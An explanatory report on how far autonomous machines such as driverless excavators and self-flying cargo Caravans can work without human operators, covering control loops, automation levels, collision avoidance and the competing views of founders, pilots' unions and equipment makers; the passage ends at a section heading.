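# How far AI systems can do physical work on their own, and why human operators remain

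## What it means for a machine to work without an operator

An operator is the person who controls a machine, or who watches it and can take control of it. Pilots and crane drivers are operators, and so is someone who follows a drone on a screen and can order it back. For more than a century, engineers have built equipment that does parts of this work. Autopilots hold an aircraft's heading, and lifts, which once needed an attendant at a lever, now stop at the right floor by themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out.

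Machines have taken over longer stretches of physical work. Some aircraft taxi, take off and land without anyone touching the controls, some excavators dig foundations with no one in the cab, and some rockets can end their own flight if they stray off course. People tend to call all these machines autonomous, but the word has several conflicting meanings. In almost all of these cases, a person still plans the work, watches it or can stop it.

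### The control cycle

A machine that acts without moment-by-moment instruction repeats four steps. It senses its surroundings and its own position, uses those readings to estimate the situation, chooses a movement, and carries it out. Then it starts again, because the movement has changed the situation.

Suppose an excavator is cutting a trench to a planned depth. Sensors measure the tilt of the boom, the arm and the bucket, the linked pieces that reach out from the body of the machine. Tilt is not depth, so the software has to work the depth out. If the pieces have lengths L₁, L₂ and L₃ and stand at angles a₁, a₂ and a₃ to the horizontal (negative when they point downwards), the height of the bucket's teeth relative to the pivot at the foot of the boom is

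L₁ sin a₁ + L₂ sin a₂ + L₃ sin a₃

A satellite receiver measures the height of the pivot, and the software adds the height of the teeth relative to the pivot to estimate where the teeth are on the site plan. If the estimate puts them 20 centimetres above the planned floor of the trench, the software picks a movement, such as lowering the boom slightly while drawing the arm in, and valves send oil to the hydraulic cylinders. All this takes a fraction of a second.

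Each step can fail differently. Mud can cover a sensor, a puddle can be misclassified as firm ground, a movement that works in sand can stall in clay, and a worn valve can respond late. A human driver runs the same cycle with eyes, ears, hands and habit. Equipment can take over some of the steps without taking over the others. A dashboard display of bucket depth, for instance, does the sensing and estimating, and the driver does the rest.

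### Task and operating conditions

Whether a machine works by itself depends on what counts as the work. *Earth-moving machinery* (2025), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), distinguishes a function, which is movement about or along a single axis (raising the boom, curling the bucket), from a task, such as digging a trench, which usually combines several functions. Equipment that holds the bucket at the right depth automates a few functions. A machine that digs the whole trench automates a task, but that task does not include refuelling or moving to the next trench. ISO classes such activities as incidental but allows them to count as tasks too, so a claim that a machine "dug all day without a driver" may or may not cover them.

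A description of such a machine should also state its operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, traffic and tasks for which the maker designed the system and, where the law requires it, an authority approved it. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. ISO has separate terms for the conditions people expect on a given site and for those around the machine at a given moment, which is useful because all three can differ. For example, a maker may have designed an excavator for dry sand in a fenced area with nobody inside, but the site is expected to have clay at one end, and on a particular morning there may also be rain and a plumber in the trench.

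Whether a machine can work without an operator depends heavily on the conditions around it. Lifts carry passengers all day without an attendant because the shaft keeps everything else out of the way. On a building site, an "autonomous operating zone", ISO's name for an area set aside for machines in autonomous mode, can partly serve the same purpose if the site manager keeps people out of it.

To describe what a machine can do, autonomy has to mean doing a stated task, under stated conditions, without a person's control inputs. Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Conduct of Flight under Automated Flight Rules* (2025), a draft proposal for new rules of the air, bases the level of autonomy only on how human and machine interact, however complex the task or the environment. That is a coherent way to sort machines by who does what, but it would put a lift and an airliner that flew itself from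 gate to gate on the same level if nobody touched the controls of either. Autonomy also belongs to a particular feature more than to a whole machine. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a guide to the vocabulary of self-driving cars, applies the levels of driving automation to features rather than vehicles, since a feature may be off or unavailable for part of a trip.

### The jobs an operator holds

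In this invented example, Ana drives an excavator on a housing site. At ten to seven she goes over the drawings with the site manager and learns that a gas main runs along the north edge. She won't dig there until someone has marked it. She walks round the machine, greases the joints and fills the tank. At twenty to eight she starts digging footings. At nine an electrician walks behind the machine, and she stops until he is clear. At half past ten the bucket scrapes concrete where the drawing shows clay. She climbs down, finds an old drain and rings the engineer, and they agree to go round it. After lunch a bucket tooth breaks, so she knocks out the pin and fits a new tooth. When rain starts to loosen the trench wall, she stops work on that side. Before going home she checks the depths with the surveyor and signs the record. If a footing turns out ten centimetres shallow, her firm pays to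 dig it again.

Moving the controls is only part of that day's work. The rest is watching, deciding whether to start or carry on, handling exceptions, servicing the machine, and answering for the result. Suppose the firm fits equipment that digs the footings by itself. From 7:40 the cab is empty, but somebody still has to deal with the gas main, the electrician, the old drain, the broken tooth, the rain and the signature. That may be Ana, standing at the fence, or the work may be split between a mechanic, a site manager and someone at a screen in another town. More equipment could take over more of the day. Cameras that recognise people and halt the machine, for example, would do part of the watching, but that is a separate engineering problem that automating the digging does not solve. The equipment also creates new work, such as loading the site plan and marking out the zone.

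When the cab is empty, a person may still be doing the digging. In teleoperation, an operator does the same job from a distance, moving the controls moment by moment. In remote supervision, a person watches from a distance and intervenes only in response to a request or an alarm, which may allow one person to look after several machines.

Standards bodies also separate these jobs, but they divide them differently. *J3016* (2016), a since-revised edition of the driving automation standard from the engineering society SAE International, excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel from its definition of the driving task. It also treats the response to a failure, the "fallback", as a separate function. A car may be able to do all the driving within its operating conditions and still need a person when something breaks, either to keep driving or to bring the car to a safe state, such as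 standing still, in which it endangers no one.

ISO's definition of an operator includes anyone who can bring the machine to its "minimum risk condition", whether on board or not. A separate role, the "supervisor of autonomous system", oversees the work but controls the machine only indirectly and performs no fallback. Under these definitions, Ana, who stands at the fence with a button that halts the excavator, is probably still an operator even though the cab is empty.

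The party responsible for the result can be one that never touches the machine. Under European drone law, the operator can be a company rather than a human being. *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?*, a guidance page from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), gives the example of a pilot who works for a company that provides drone services. The company is the "drone operator" and the employee is the "remote pilot".

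### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the control cycle, or a larger cycle of decisions around it. A person is in the loop if the cycle cannot continue without their action. Ana would be in the loop if she had to approve every scoop. A person is on the loop if the machine continues without their action while they watch and can intervene. A person is out of the loop if they cannot intervene, or cannot do so soon enough to matter.

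An operator's control depends as much on having time to intervene as on having buttons to press. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on medical devices from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, distinguishes devices by whether the user can intervene "in a timely fashion", and mentions robotic eye surgery as a case where taking the human out of the loop may be safer. A supervisor can also go from being on the loop to being out of it without any change to the equipment. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* lists boredom, the speed of events and network delays among the reasons.

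Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which loop is meant. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot decides to launch it and the missile then guides itself to the target, so the pilot is in the loop for the launch and out of it for the guidance. Similarly, Ana might be in the loop for starting each trench, on it for the digging, and out of it for valve corrections that happen too fast for her to see.

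*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on the US Department of Defense's use of AI, argues that the concept of a human in or on the loop helped with simpler systems but has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown more complex. It adds that the concept gives people some comfort that humans are ultimately accountable. The criticism seems fair when the phrase "human in the loop" is used alone, but the phrase is still useful when it is tied to a named decision, because readers then know who must act before that decision takes effect.

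Legal and technical definitions of autonomy differ on how much human involvement they allow. The drone rules of the European Union (2025) define an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene, so a drone that flies its whole route by itself is not in autonomous operation if a pilot on the ground can still call it back. ISO's definition excludes interaction by an operator but allows limited interaction by a supervisor, so an excavator that digs by itself while a supervisor watches is autonomous.

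### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying undersea vehicles, published a ten-level scale of how a person and a computer can share a decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the scale the form that engineers now usually cite. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 the computer acts and then tells the person everything it did. At level 8 it tells the person only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only what the software selects. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

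The paper's own advance was to apply the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These are close to the steps of the control cycle, and a system can be at a different level on each. For example, an excavator might track its own bucket and finish the cut to the right depth, while the driver chooses where to dig. With a boulder-clearing machine, a person might study a video picture and mark a boulder, while software works out the grip and lifts it. If each machine's levels were averaged, both might come out near the middle of the scale, even though the excavator needs someone who can judge the ground and the boulder machine needs someone with good eyesight and a reliable video link.

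A single scale from 1 to 10 also can't represent automation that gives a person more control, such as an automatic depth limit that helps a driver control the shape of a trench. The scale also leaves out the task, the operating conditions, who takes over after a failure, and who maintains the machine. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that the published levels had been taken more seriously than expected.

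### Scripted automation and learned control

Two machines can do the same task under the same conditions, with the same person watching, but differ in where their behaviour comes from.

Scripted automation is control by rules and equations that engineers wrote and can inspect. The trench-cutting excavator can work this way. Let e be the gap between the bucket's teeth and the planned floor of the trench. The rule may be to open the lowering valve in proportion to the gap:

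u = k × e

where u is the valve opening and k is a number that an engineer chose. Anyone who has the rule can calculate beforehand that a gap of 20 centimetres will open the valve twice as far as a gap of 10, and that the valve will close when the gap is gone. The same person can see what is missing. Nothing in the rule refers to pipes, so the machine will dig through one.

Learned control is control by a model that engineers have trained on data. It is a fair candidate for filling a bucket well in mixed soil, because experienced drivers do this by feel and cannot fully explain how. Engineers can record the camera images, oil pressures and joystick movements from thousands of scoops by skilled drivers, then have a computer adjust the numbers in a neural network, often millions of them, until its outputs resemble what the drivers did. Because nobody wrote the resulting behaviour down or can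 simply read it off the numbers, engineers have to test the network to find out what it does. If the recordings contain no frozen clay, for example, they need to try the network in frozen clay.

Many machines combine learned models with scripted rules. For example, a learned model may look for people in a camera image, and a scripted rule stops the machine when the model recognises someone.

"Autonomous" can describe both scripted and learned machines. ISO's definition requires operation "by automatic means" without specifying which means. According to *Autonomous Operations Basics*, an aviation reference article, ASTM International, another standards body, defines an automated system as one that carries out a predefined process, perhaps with a person who can override it, and an autonomous system as one that makes decisions independently in pursuit of a goal. ASTM's autonomous systems are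 "governed by rules and strategies", which does not require any learning. An excavator running on u = k × e, alone in its zone with a supervisor in the office, is autonomous by ISO's definition and probably only automated by ASTM's. Neither label shows that a learned model controls the machine, and a long record of safe work by a scripted machine is weak evidence about what a learned one would do in its place.

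## Three views on whether the operator can leave

The people who build, fly and hire these machines disagree about the operator's future. Founders of autonomy companies tend to see the operator's seat as temporary. Airline pilots' unions want qualified people on board wherever lives depend on it. Equipment makers and contractors mostly expect the operator to move to a different job on the same site. All three groups have income at stake, so their claims need checking, but that doesn't determine whether their arguments are sound.

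### The operator as a passing stage

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, fits Cessna Caravans with equipment that taxis, takes off and lands. The Caravan is a single-engine turboprop that carries parcels and medical supplies to small towns. Robert Rose, who once directed flight software at SpaceX, founded the company in 2017 with Juerg Frefel, another SpaceX engineer. His main argument for the equipment is safety. In *Statement of Robert W. Rose*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Rose (2025) said that technologies such as automatic landing and collision avoidance "will prevent the most common causes of fatal aviation accidents". If a pilot's mistake would start an accident, equipment that cannot make that mistake prevents it. Tim Burns, chief technology officer of Merlin, another company that automates flight, makes a comparison with cars. In *Merlin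 CTO*, Burns (2026) puts road deaths from human error at nearly 40,000 a year and writes that he does not understand "all the fuss about autonomy".

Rose also thinks the present arrangement wastes pilots. He called cargo pilots "grossly underutilized" in an interview with Kahn (2020) for *Cessna makes history by taking off and landing with no one aboard*. He wants to move the pilot to a ground station, where the pilot would talk to air traffic control and press a button for a whole takeoff rather than steer the aircraft remotely. One pilot could then conduct many more flights a day, at a much lower cost to the carrier. In an April 2026 statement from Reliable Robotics, he combined this commercial argument with one about safety, saying automation allows "greater levels of throughput at even higher levels of safety".

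Danger is another reason. Joby Aviation, which is developing an electric air taxi, also has a self-flying Caravan that uses technology it acquired from the startup Xwing in 2024. In the company's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026), founder JoeBen Bevirt talks of delivering supplies, responding to emergencies and helping to "keep people out of harm's way". Military customers want the same thing. Rose's testimony quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, as saying that uncrewed logistics lets him "never send a human to do something a machine can do".

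The argument from danger on building sites rests on the death rate. Bedrock Robotics (2026), which converts excavators to dig with an empty cab, points out that construction workers are 7.5% of the American workforce but suffer 20% of workplace deaths, which makes their death rate about three times that of other workers. The deaths have many causes, including falls from roofs, so an empty cab could prevent only some of them. Boris Sofman, Bedrock's chief executive, envisions "coordinated fleets that self-orchestrate entire scopes of work". Such fleets would not tire, and the investor Joe Lonsdale, whose firm 8VC backs Bedrock, introduced a podcast with Sofman by asking what would happen if AI could run heavy machinery "autonomously 24/7".

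The founders share an expectation but use different technologies. "We don't use AI on the airplane," Rose told NBAA, the American business aviation association. His aircraft runs on scripted automation, whereas Bedrock uses a single learned control model, which it has trained on tens of thousands of hours in the field.

In the near term, the companies also promise only that the operator will leave the machine and that each flight or trench will need fewer people. Joby's remote pilot remains the pilot in command, the person legally in charge of the flight, and a safety pilot rides along on some trips. Bedrock's excavator starts work after a site manager has set the plan.

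They have a lot at stake in that promise. Investors now value Rose's company at more than $1 billion, according to *Reliable Robotics raises $115M and tops $1bn for self-flying planes* (Dina, 2026), and Rose mentions a $17.4 million contract with the US Air Force in his testimony. Bedrock has raised $350 million.

### A qualified person on board

The best-organised opposition comes from airline pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) has over 80,000 members at 42 American and Canadian airlines, according to AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In*. Its allies are the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), which has member unions in over 70 countries, and the European Cockpit Association (ECA).

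The unions' dispute with manufacturers also covers two proposals that would keep at least one pilot on board. Under extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would be alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rested elsewhere on the aircraft. Under single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be on board. The unions oppose both. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, said in the union's *Multiplying Engagement* (2026), "No business case justifies reducing the crew on the flight deck."

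Their most concrete argument is that a pilot can collapse. ECA's *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a position paper from 2021, refers to the "1% rule", under which aviation doctors let a pilot fly in a crew of two if the risk of sudden incapacitation is no more than about 1% a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the risk is roughly

0.01 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1 in a million per hour

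ECA credits the second pilot with reducing the risk of a fatal accident from this cause by a factor of 1,000, to about one in a billion per hour. An airline that removes that pilot has to achieve the same reduction some other way.

Christian Scherer, then the new head of Airbus's commercial aircraft business, said in 2024 that with a one-man cockpit "you might as well go to a zero-man cockpit", as AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative* reports. An aircraft that must survive the loss of its only pilot has to be able to finish the flight with none. Scherer called single-pilot airliners technologically feasible. ECA, whose slogan is "One Means None", starts from much the same premise but sees it as a reason to keep two pilots.

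ECA responds to the argument from human error by arguing that accident records show only part of what pilots do. It concedes that people introduce some failures, but says they also catch equipment failures and handle situations the designers did not foresee. Investigators document accidents in detail, but almost nobody collects data on the ordinary days when a crew notices a problem and fixes it. A comparison that counts pilots' mistakes but not the problems they fix will exaggerate what an airline gains by removing pilots. Drawing on 28 years of airline flying, Ambrosi wrote in Fortune (2024) that "technology fails, even on the flight deck of a new airliner".

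The paper also asks manufacturers why, if the new automation makes flying safer, they shouldn't install it in cockpits with two pilots and make those safer still. This objection applies however good the automation becomes, unless the second pilot adds nothing or gets in the way. ECA favours automation that helps a full crew.

The unions also reject help from a distance as a substitute. ECA argues that a pilot on the ground sees only what the data link transmits and may lose time understanding an emergency, particularly when following several aircraft. A colleague asleep in the cabin may take up to 20 minutes to recover full concentration after waking. One airline pilot in ALPA's *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* doubts that "a computer or a remote pilot" can make urgent decisions the way an experienced crew on board can.

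The unions suspect money is the real motive. In August 2025, IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA, which represent pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers, submitted *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* to the International Civil Aviation Organization. The paper describes the concept as "fundamentally rooted in economic arguments". Airbus has presented it as a way to let tired pilots rest. Dave Semanchik, an ALPA attorney, replied that countries with tired pilots need "better fatigue and rest rules, not fewer pilots", as Francis (2025) reports in *RCO Update*.

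ALPA is a union, and its members' jobs depend on the outcome. Francis counts 190 members of the House and 35 senators who signed letters supporting two-pilot crews after ALPA lobbied for them. ALPA's case is also mainly about airliners. The spending restrictions it won from Congress cover the federal rules for scheduled airlines, known as Part 121, whereas Reliable's small cargo carrier flies under Part 135. A Caravan carrying only parcels has no pilot or passengers on board to put at risk, but it still flies over people and shares the sky with airliners. ALPA plans to press for consistent safety standards as new kinds of aircraft and operators enter that airspace.

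### The operator in a different job

Ogi Redzic, who runs the digital division of Caterpillar, the largest maker of heavy equipment, expects more automation but also a continuing need for people. "Humans won't be out of the loop anytime soon," he told Observer in September 2026. Caterpillar's driverless trucks have worked in mines for years, but he considers building sites more complex. The company is therefore starting with what he calls task autonomy, in which a single machine carries out one assigned task. Workers would become site supervisors, overseeing machines instead of driving them. In the earlier example, Ana would hand over the digging but still deal with the gas main, the old drain and the rain.

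Redzic bases his reasoning partly on his estimate that up to 40% of the time on a typical building site is unproductive, because people are waiting for another machine to finish or looking for the original drawings. Replacing a driver does not shorten the wait, but software that coordinates several machines might, and he expects to see it in five to ten years. Somebody would still have to decide what the site needs and respond when the plan is wrong.

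Contractors describe the change in similar terms. Sundt Construction is using Bedrock's excavators on a water treatment plant in Nevada. Sundt's chief executive, Cade Rowley, says in Bedrock's announcement that the partnership lets skilled crews "focus on the work where their experience matters most". The trade press takes a similar view. Construction Equipment's *How Close Is Construction to Fully Autonomous Jobsites?* (2026) predicts that automation will be gradual and that every site will still need people. In TechRadar's interview *Construction sites are probably one of the hardest environments you could ask*, the interviewee recalls people asking ten years ago whether robots would replace builders, and says the conversation is "much more practical" now.

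This view suits the interests of those who hold it. Caterpillar sells machines, parts and software to firms whose crews may fear for their jobs, so promising that people will stay helps sales. Rowley's remark appears in a supplier's press release, although Sundt's employees own the company and so share in any gains. Redzic also says that with repetitive tasks automated, "you don't need as many people to complete a job". The operator's role can survive while the number of operators per project falls, and that number matters more for employment.

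Over the next few years, Redzic's site supervisor and Rose's ground-station pilot would have fairly similar roles, since both would work away from the machine but remain responsible for part of its work. The founders expect to need that person less with each improvement in the equipment, while Redzic expects the improvements to create new things to supervise.

### The labour shortage

Founders and equipment makers both base their arguments on a shortage of skilled workers. According to Redzic, nearly 40% of today's equipment operators will retire by 2031, about 40,000 technicians retire in the United States every year, and construction vacancies take twice as long to fill as before the Covid pandemic. Bedrock adds that mastering an excavator typically takes five years or more, so a beginner hired in 2026 would become an expert in about 2031. By comparison, Bedrock says it can fit its equipment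 to an existing machine in a day.

Some of these figures may be unreliable. Bedrock says that 20% of construction workers are over 55 and that more than 40% of the industry will retire within five years. For both to be true, at least half of those retiring would have to be 55 or younger today. Redzic's figure is easier to believe because it covers only equipment operators, who may be older than the average builder, but like Bedrock's, it comes from a company that sells a solution to the problem.

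Pilots' unions draw the opposite conclusion from a similar wave of retirements. IFALPA and its partners say that thousands of experienced pilots are about to leave and thousands of new ones will join, and that newcomers learn the job by sitting beside veterans for whole flights. By this reasoning, a shortage of experience is the worst time to reduce crews. Construction has the same difficulty, since the supervisor who can tell that an automated trench is going wrong probably learned that by digging trenches. Redzic would address this by having software coach beginners by voice, without a senior operator next to them.

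A labor shortage explains why a contractor or an airline would want a machine that works alone, but it is not evidence that the machine can do so safely. It is also about as good a reason for supervision as for removing the operator entirely, because having one experienced person supervise three excavators relieves the shortage too.

### The 2020 forecast for cargo flights

Rose has put dates on his expectations, so they can be compared with what happened. In September 2019 his company, Reliable, flew a four-seat Cessna for 15 minutes near San Jose with nobody on board. In August 2020, Kahn reported, Rose predicted that Reliable would begin commercial autonomous cargo deliveries in the United States within two years. He believed existing regulations allowed the long-distance flights he had in mind.

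Those deliveries had still not begun in October 2026. That March, the City of Albuquerque Aviation Department (2026) and Reliable announced that they had won a place in a federal test programme. They said that completing it would mark the country's first commercial regional cargo service by a large uncrewed aircraft. U.S. Department of Transportation officials expected test operations in August. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the flights were under way by late October, and *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026) describes them as a demonstration.

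Rose told Congress in December 2025 that his airline would operate remotely piloted cargo flights "over the next two years". *Gli ex ingegneri di SpaceX che sviluppano gli aerei senza pilota* (2026), by the Italian news agency AGI, reports different figures for certification that he gave TechCrunch in October 2026. He expected approval in 18 to 24 months for a system that works with a pilot in the cockpit, and in no less than three years for flights without one. As AGI points out, these are the company's targets, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not confirmed them. Both statements can be true, because the federal programme is meant to allow some commercial services before certification. Even so, Rose thought in 2020 that the service was two years away, and he now expects its approval to take at least three more years.

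The missed date casts more doubt on Rose's timing than on his claim that the aircraft can fly itself, since one of his aircraft had already flown with no one aboard when he made the forecast. AGI names FAA certification as the main remaining obstacle. Rose told Congress that poor cooperation between FAA departments used to hold such projects back but had improved. Pilots' unions would presumably say that a regulator should take its time before removing a pilot.

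### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, including what the machines have already done. Joby reports more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours, but such totals mean little without knowing the conditions, who was watching and how often that person stepped in.

Some machines are harder to make safe after a failure than others. Bedrock says its excavator halts if a person comes too close, and a halted excavator is usually safe. ECA notes that an aircraft "cannot simply pull over and stop". An argument for removing the operator from an excavator may therefore not justify removing the pilots from an aircraft, even if the equipment in both is equally good.

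Even the founders disagree about what would count as proof. Bedrock says a year of supervised testing on working sites has shown that its machines are ready. On the aviation podcast The Vertical Space, Rose described as "just bogus" the idea that a system is safe because it has worked for several thousand hours. He said such evidence gets you to "10 to the minus two, maybe", or one failure in a hundred.

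The founders and the unions also disagree about whether pilots make flying safer. Rose points to accidents that pilots cause, while ECA points to accidents that pilots prevent, which nobody records. The savings Rose promises depend on a remote pilot handling more flights than a pilot on board can, but ECA doubts that someone following several aircraft can grasp an emergency in time.

The last question is whether progress on computers carries over to physical work. Sofman calls the physical economy "the next great frontier for machine learning", while Rose keeps machine learning off his aircraft. Redzic's division is already putting software into service that AI developed entirely, from concept to deployment, and he says the division can do three times the work with 20 to 30% more people. But on building sites, the same company is starting with one machine and one task at a time.

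## What aircraft now do without a pilot at the controls

Small cargo aircraft can now complete a flight from one parking stand to another without anyone on board touching the controls. Joby's automated Caravan did this several times in September 2026 while crossing the United States in stages. A safety pilot sat in the cockpit, ready to take over, and a remote pilot on the ground was in charge. One leg of such a trip shows what the software does and what the two pilots still do.

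### Taxi and takeoff

People plan the flight, load the cargo, inspect the aircraft and enter the route. The remote pilot then watches the flight from a ground station. Joby Aviation says the job includes updating the flight plan and talking to air traffic control.

Before an aircraft moves at an airport with a control tower, a controller tells the pilot by radio which taxiways to use, and the pilot repeats the route back. On Joby's flights, the remote pilot talks to the tower through the Caravan's standard radios, so the tower needs no special equipment. The remote pilot presumably also turns the spoken route into one the software can follow.

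Steering along that route suits scripted automation. The software compares the aircraft's position with the taxiway centreline on a stored map and turns the nose wheel to correct any difference, much as the trench-cutting excavator adjusts its bucket to match the planned floor. A fuel truck parked across the taxiway is harder to handle because it isn't on the map. Joby's system came from Xwing, whose work included computer vision, according to Case in *‘First’ trans-USA autonomous flight*. Computer vision usually relies on learned models, so Joby's Caravan probably combines learned perception with scripted steering. Reliable's Caravan uses no AI on board, so it has to rely on rules, conventional sensors and people.

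Takeoff varies less from day to day, so it is easier to write down as rules. The controller clears the aircraft to take off and the remote pilot acknowledges. The software sets the engine power, keeps the aircraft on the centreline, checks the speed and engine readings, and raises the nose at a speed that depends on the aircraft's weight, which a person still has to supply correctly. If a reading goes outside its limits early enough, the software can cut the power and apply the brakes.

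### Navigation and the radio

In the air, the aircraft's software does roughly what autopilots have done for decades. The flight plan is a list of points with an altitude for each, and the software steers to the next one. Reliable's "always-on autopilot" also handles the taxi, takeoff and landing, according to the March announcement from the City of Albuquerque Aviation Department. The company expects it to reduce two common kinds of fatal accident, in which a pilot either loses control or flies a working aircraft into the ground.

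Controllers keep changing the plan during a flight by telling the pilot, mostly by voice, to climb, turn, slow down or call the next controller on another frequency. The remote pilot answers and enters the change, and the software flies it. Some towers still use paper flight strips. Albuquerque's airport, where Reliable's cargo airline is based, is due to replace its paper strips with electronic ones by August 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics* (2026).

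SkyGrid, a subsidiary of the air taxi developer Wisk, is working on a replacement for voice radio. AIN's *FAA eVTOL Integration Pilot Program Flips the Script on AAM Certification* (2026) describes a system in which aircraft would receive digital instructions from controllers and communicate directly with one another. Until airports have a similar system, an aircraft in controlled airspace needs a person who can talk to controllers by radio, even if that person never steers the aircraft.

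### Finding and avoiding other aircraft

American flight rules require anyone operating an aircraft to watch for and avoid other aircraft whenever the weather is clear enough, even when a controller is also watching. Pilots call this duty "see and avoid". An aircraft with an empty cockpit instead needs "detect and avoid" technology, which uses sensors and software to find other aircraft and steer clear of them.

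Many aircraft carry transponders, radios that transmit their identity and altitude, which makes these "cooperative" aircraft fairly easy to find. Others, including some gliders and old light aircraft, transmit nothing and must be found with radar or cameras. Reliable has built its own radar to detect them. Elbadil's *ريلايبل روبوتيكس تجمع ١١٥ مليون دولار وتتجاوز تريليون دولار في التقييم* (2026), an Arabic report on the company's latest funding, says the radar has no moving parts and that Rose expects approval for it by the end of 2027.

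After finding another aircraft, the software estimates how long the two have before they meet. The simplest estimate is

time = distance apart ÷ closing speed

If a Caravan at 150 knots and a light aircraft at 90 knots are flying straight towards each other, they are closing at 240 knots (nautical miles an hour). From 3 nautical miles apart, they would meet in 45 seconds.

The system then has two jobs. The first is to "remain well clear" by changing course gently while there is plenty of time. The American standard for large drones sets the boundary at about 4,000 feet to the side and 450 feet above or below, together with a limit on the time left. If the aircraft cross that boundary anyway, the second job is collision avoidance, an urgent manoeuvre to keep them from hitting each other.

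For both jobs Reliable uses ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which the FAA developed to improve on TCAS II, the system most airliners carry. TCAS II relies largely on thresholds that engineers set. When the time left before a possible collision and the difference in height both fall below them, it issues an instruction to the pilot to climb or descend. ACAS X looks up its advice in a table. To build the table, engineers described how aircraft tend to move and how far the sensors may be wrong, and they assigned a penalty to each bad outcome. Before any flight, a computer then calculated which advice has the lowest expected penalty in each of a vast number of situations.

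A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the costs work. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 points and telling the aircraft to climb costs 10, because unnecessary climbs are a nuisance and can cause new conflicts. The expected cost is

10,000 × chance of collision + cost of the advice

Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 10 to advising a climb. If flying level carries a 1 in 500 chance of collision, its expected penalty is 20. If climbing cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000, its expected penalty is 1 + 10 = 11, so the system advises a climb. If flying level carries only a 1 in 2,000 chance, its expected penalty is 5, and the system gives no advice, since even a perfectly safe climb would carry a penalty of 10. The real calculation also accounts for the option to wait, because advice may turn out to be unnecessary a second later.

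ACAS X is closer to scripted automation than to learned control. The entries in its table are computed from a model and penalties that engineers chose, rather than written by hand, and the same entry always gives the same advice. The table is too large for anyone to read through, so engineers still have to test it on many simulated encounters.

Reliable Robotics tested its version for the FAA around the public airport at Hollister, California. It connected real equipment to simulated flights and then flew prearranged encounters, using prototype ACAS X hardware and a prototype ground radar. The main finding was that ACAS X behaved differently near the airport than en route. Pilots want this because aircraft queuing to land routinely pass closer together than aircraft en route, and a system that kept its en-route distances would raise the alarm over normal traffic.

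The company's accounts differ on how much the remote pilot does. When it announced the Hollister tests, it said the system gives the remote pilot alerts and guidance for a manoeuvre, and the pilot remains responsible for keeping clear of other aircraft. In March 2026, it said the radar and ACAS X together mitigate conflicts "autonomously". Both accounts can be true if the pilot handles the early, gentle turns and the software handles the last few seconds, or if the design changed between the two announcements. The difference matters because, if a person must approve a turn, a delay on the radio link would use up part of those 45 seconds.

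For the same reason, Joby's claim of "zero control inputs" is narrower than it appears, because it covers only what the safety pilot did with the controls. A safety pilot also looks out of the window, and could warn the remote pilot about a glider without touching the controls.

### Weather, approach and landing

Joby says its Caravan rerouted around thunderstorms "in real time" on the way across the country. Rerouting involves noticing the storm, choosing a way around it, getting the controller's agreement and flying the new course. The software flew the new course, and the remote pilot spoke to the controller. The remote pilot may also have noticed the storm and chosen the way around it, since updating the flight plan is part of that job. In 2023, Reliable showed that it could reroute an aircraft in simulated weather by sending a new flight plan while a test pilot on board observed, according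 to FreightWaves' *Reliable Robotics achieves milestone for uncrewed cargo flight*.

Airliners have been able to land automatically since the 1960s. They follow radio beams from equipment beside the runway. Many small airports lack this equipment, so the Caravan needs another way to find the runway. Joby's Caravan uses onboard sensors and external imagery to land at unfamiliar airfields, according to *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* (Clouse, 2025), written for the US Air Force's research laboratory.

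The last few seconds need a smooth change from descending to rolling. A standard scripted rule makes the rate of descent proportional to the height of the wheels above the runway:

v = h ÷ T

where v is the rate of descent, h is the height and T is a time that an engineer chose. With T at 5 seconds, an aircraft 12 metres up descends at 2.4 metres per second, and at 3 metres it descends at only 0.6. By itself the rule would leave the aircraft skimming just above the runway, because the descent slows as the ground gets closer, so engineers add a small extra rate of descent to put the wheels down.

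A scripted rule can also make the aircraft abandon a landing if it is too far off the centreline. Noticing a vehicle on the runway is a different kind of task. On these flights, the cameras, the controller or the safety pilot could have been responsible for it.

### Joby's flights with a safety pilot

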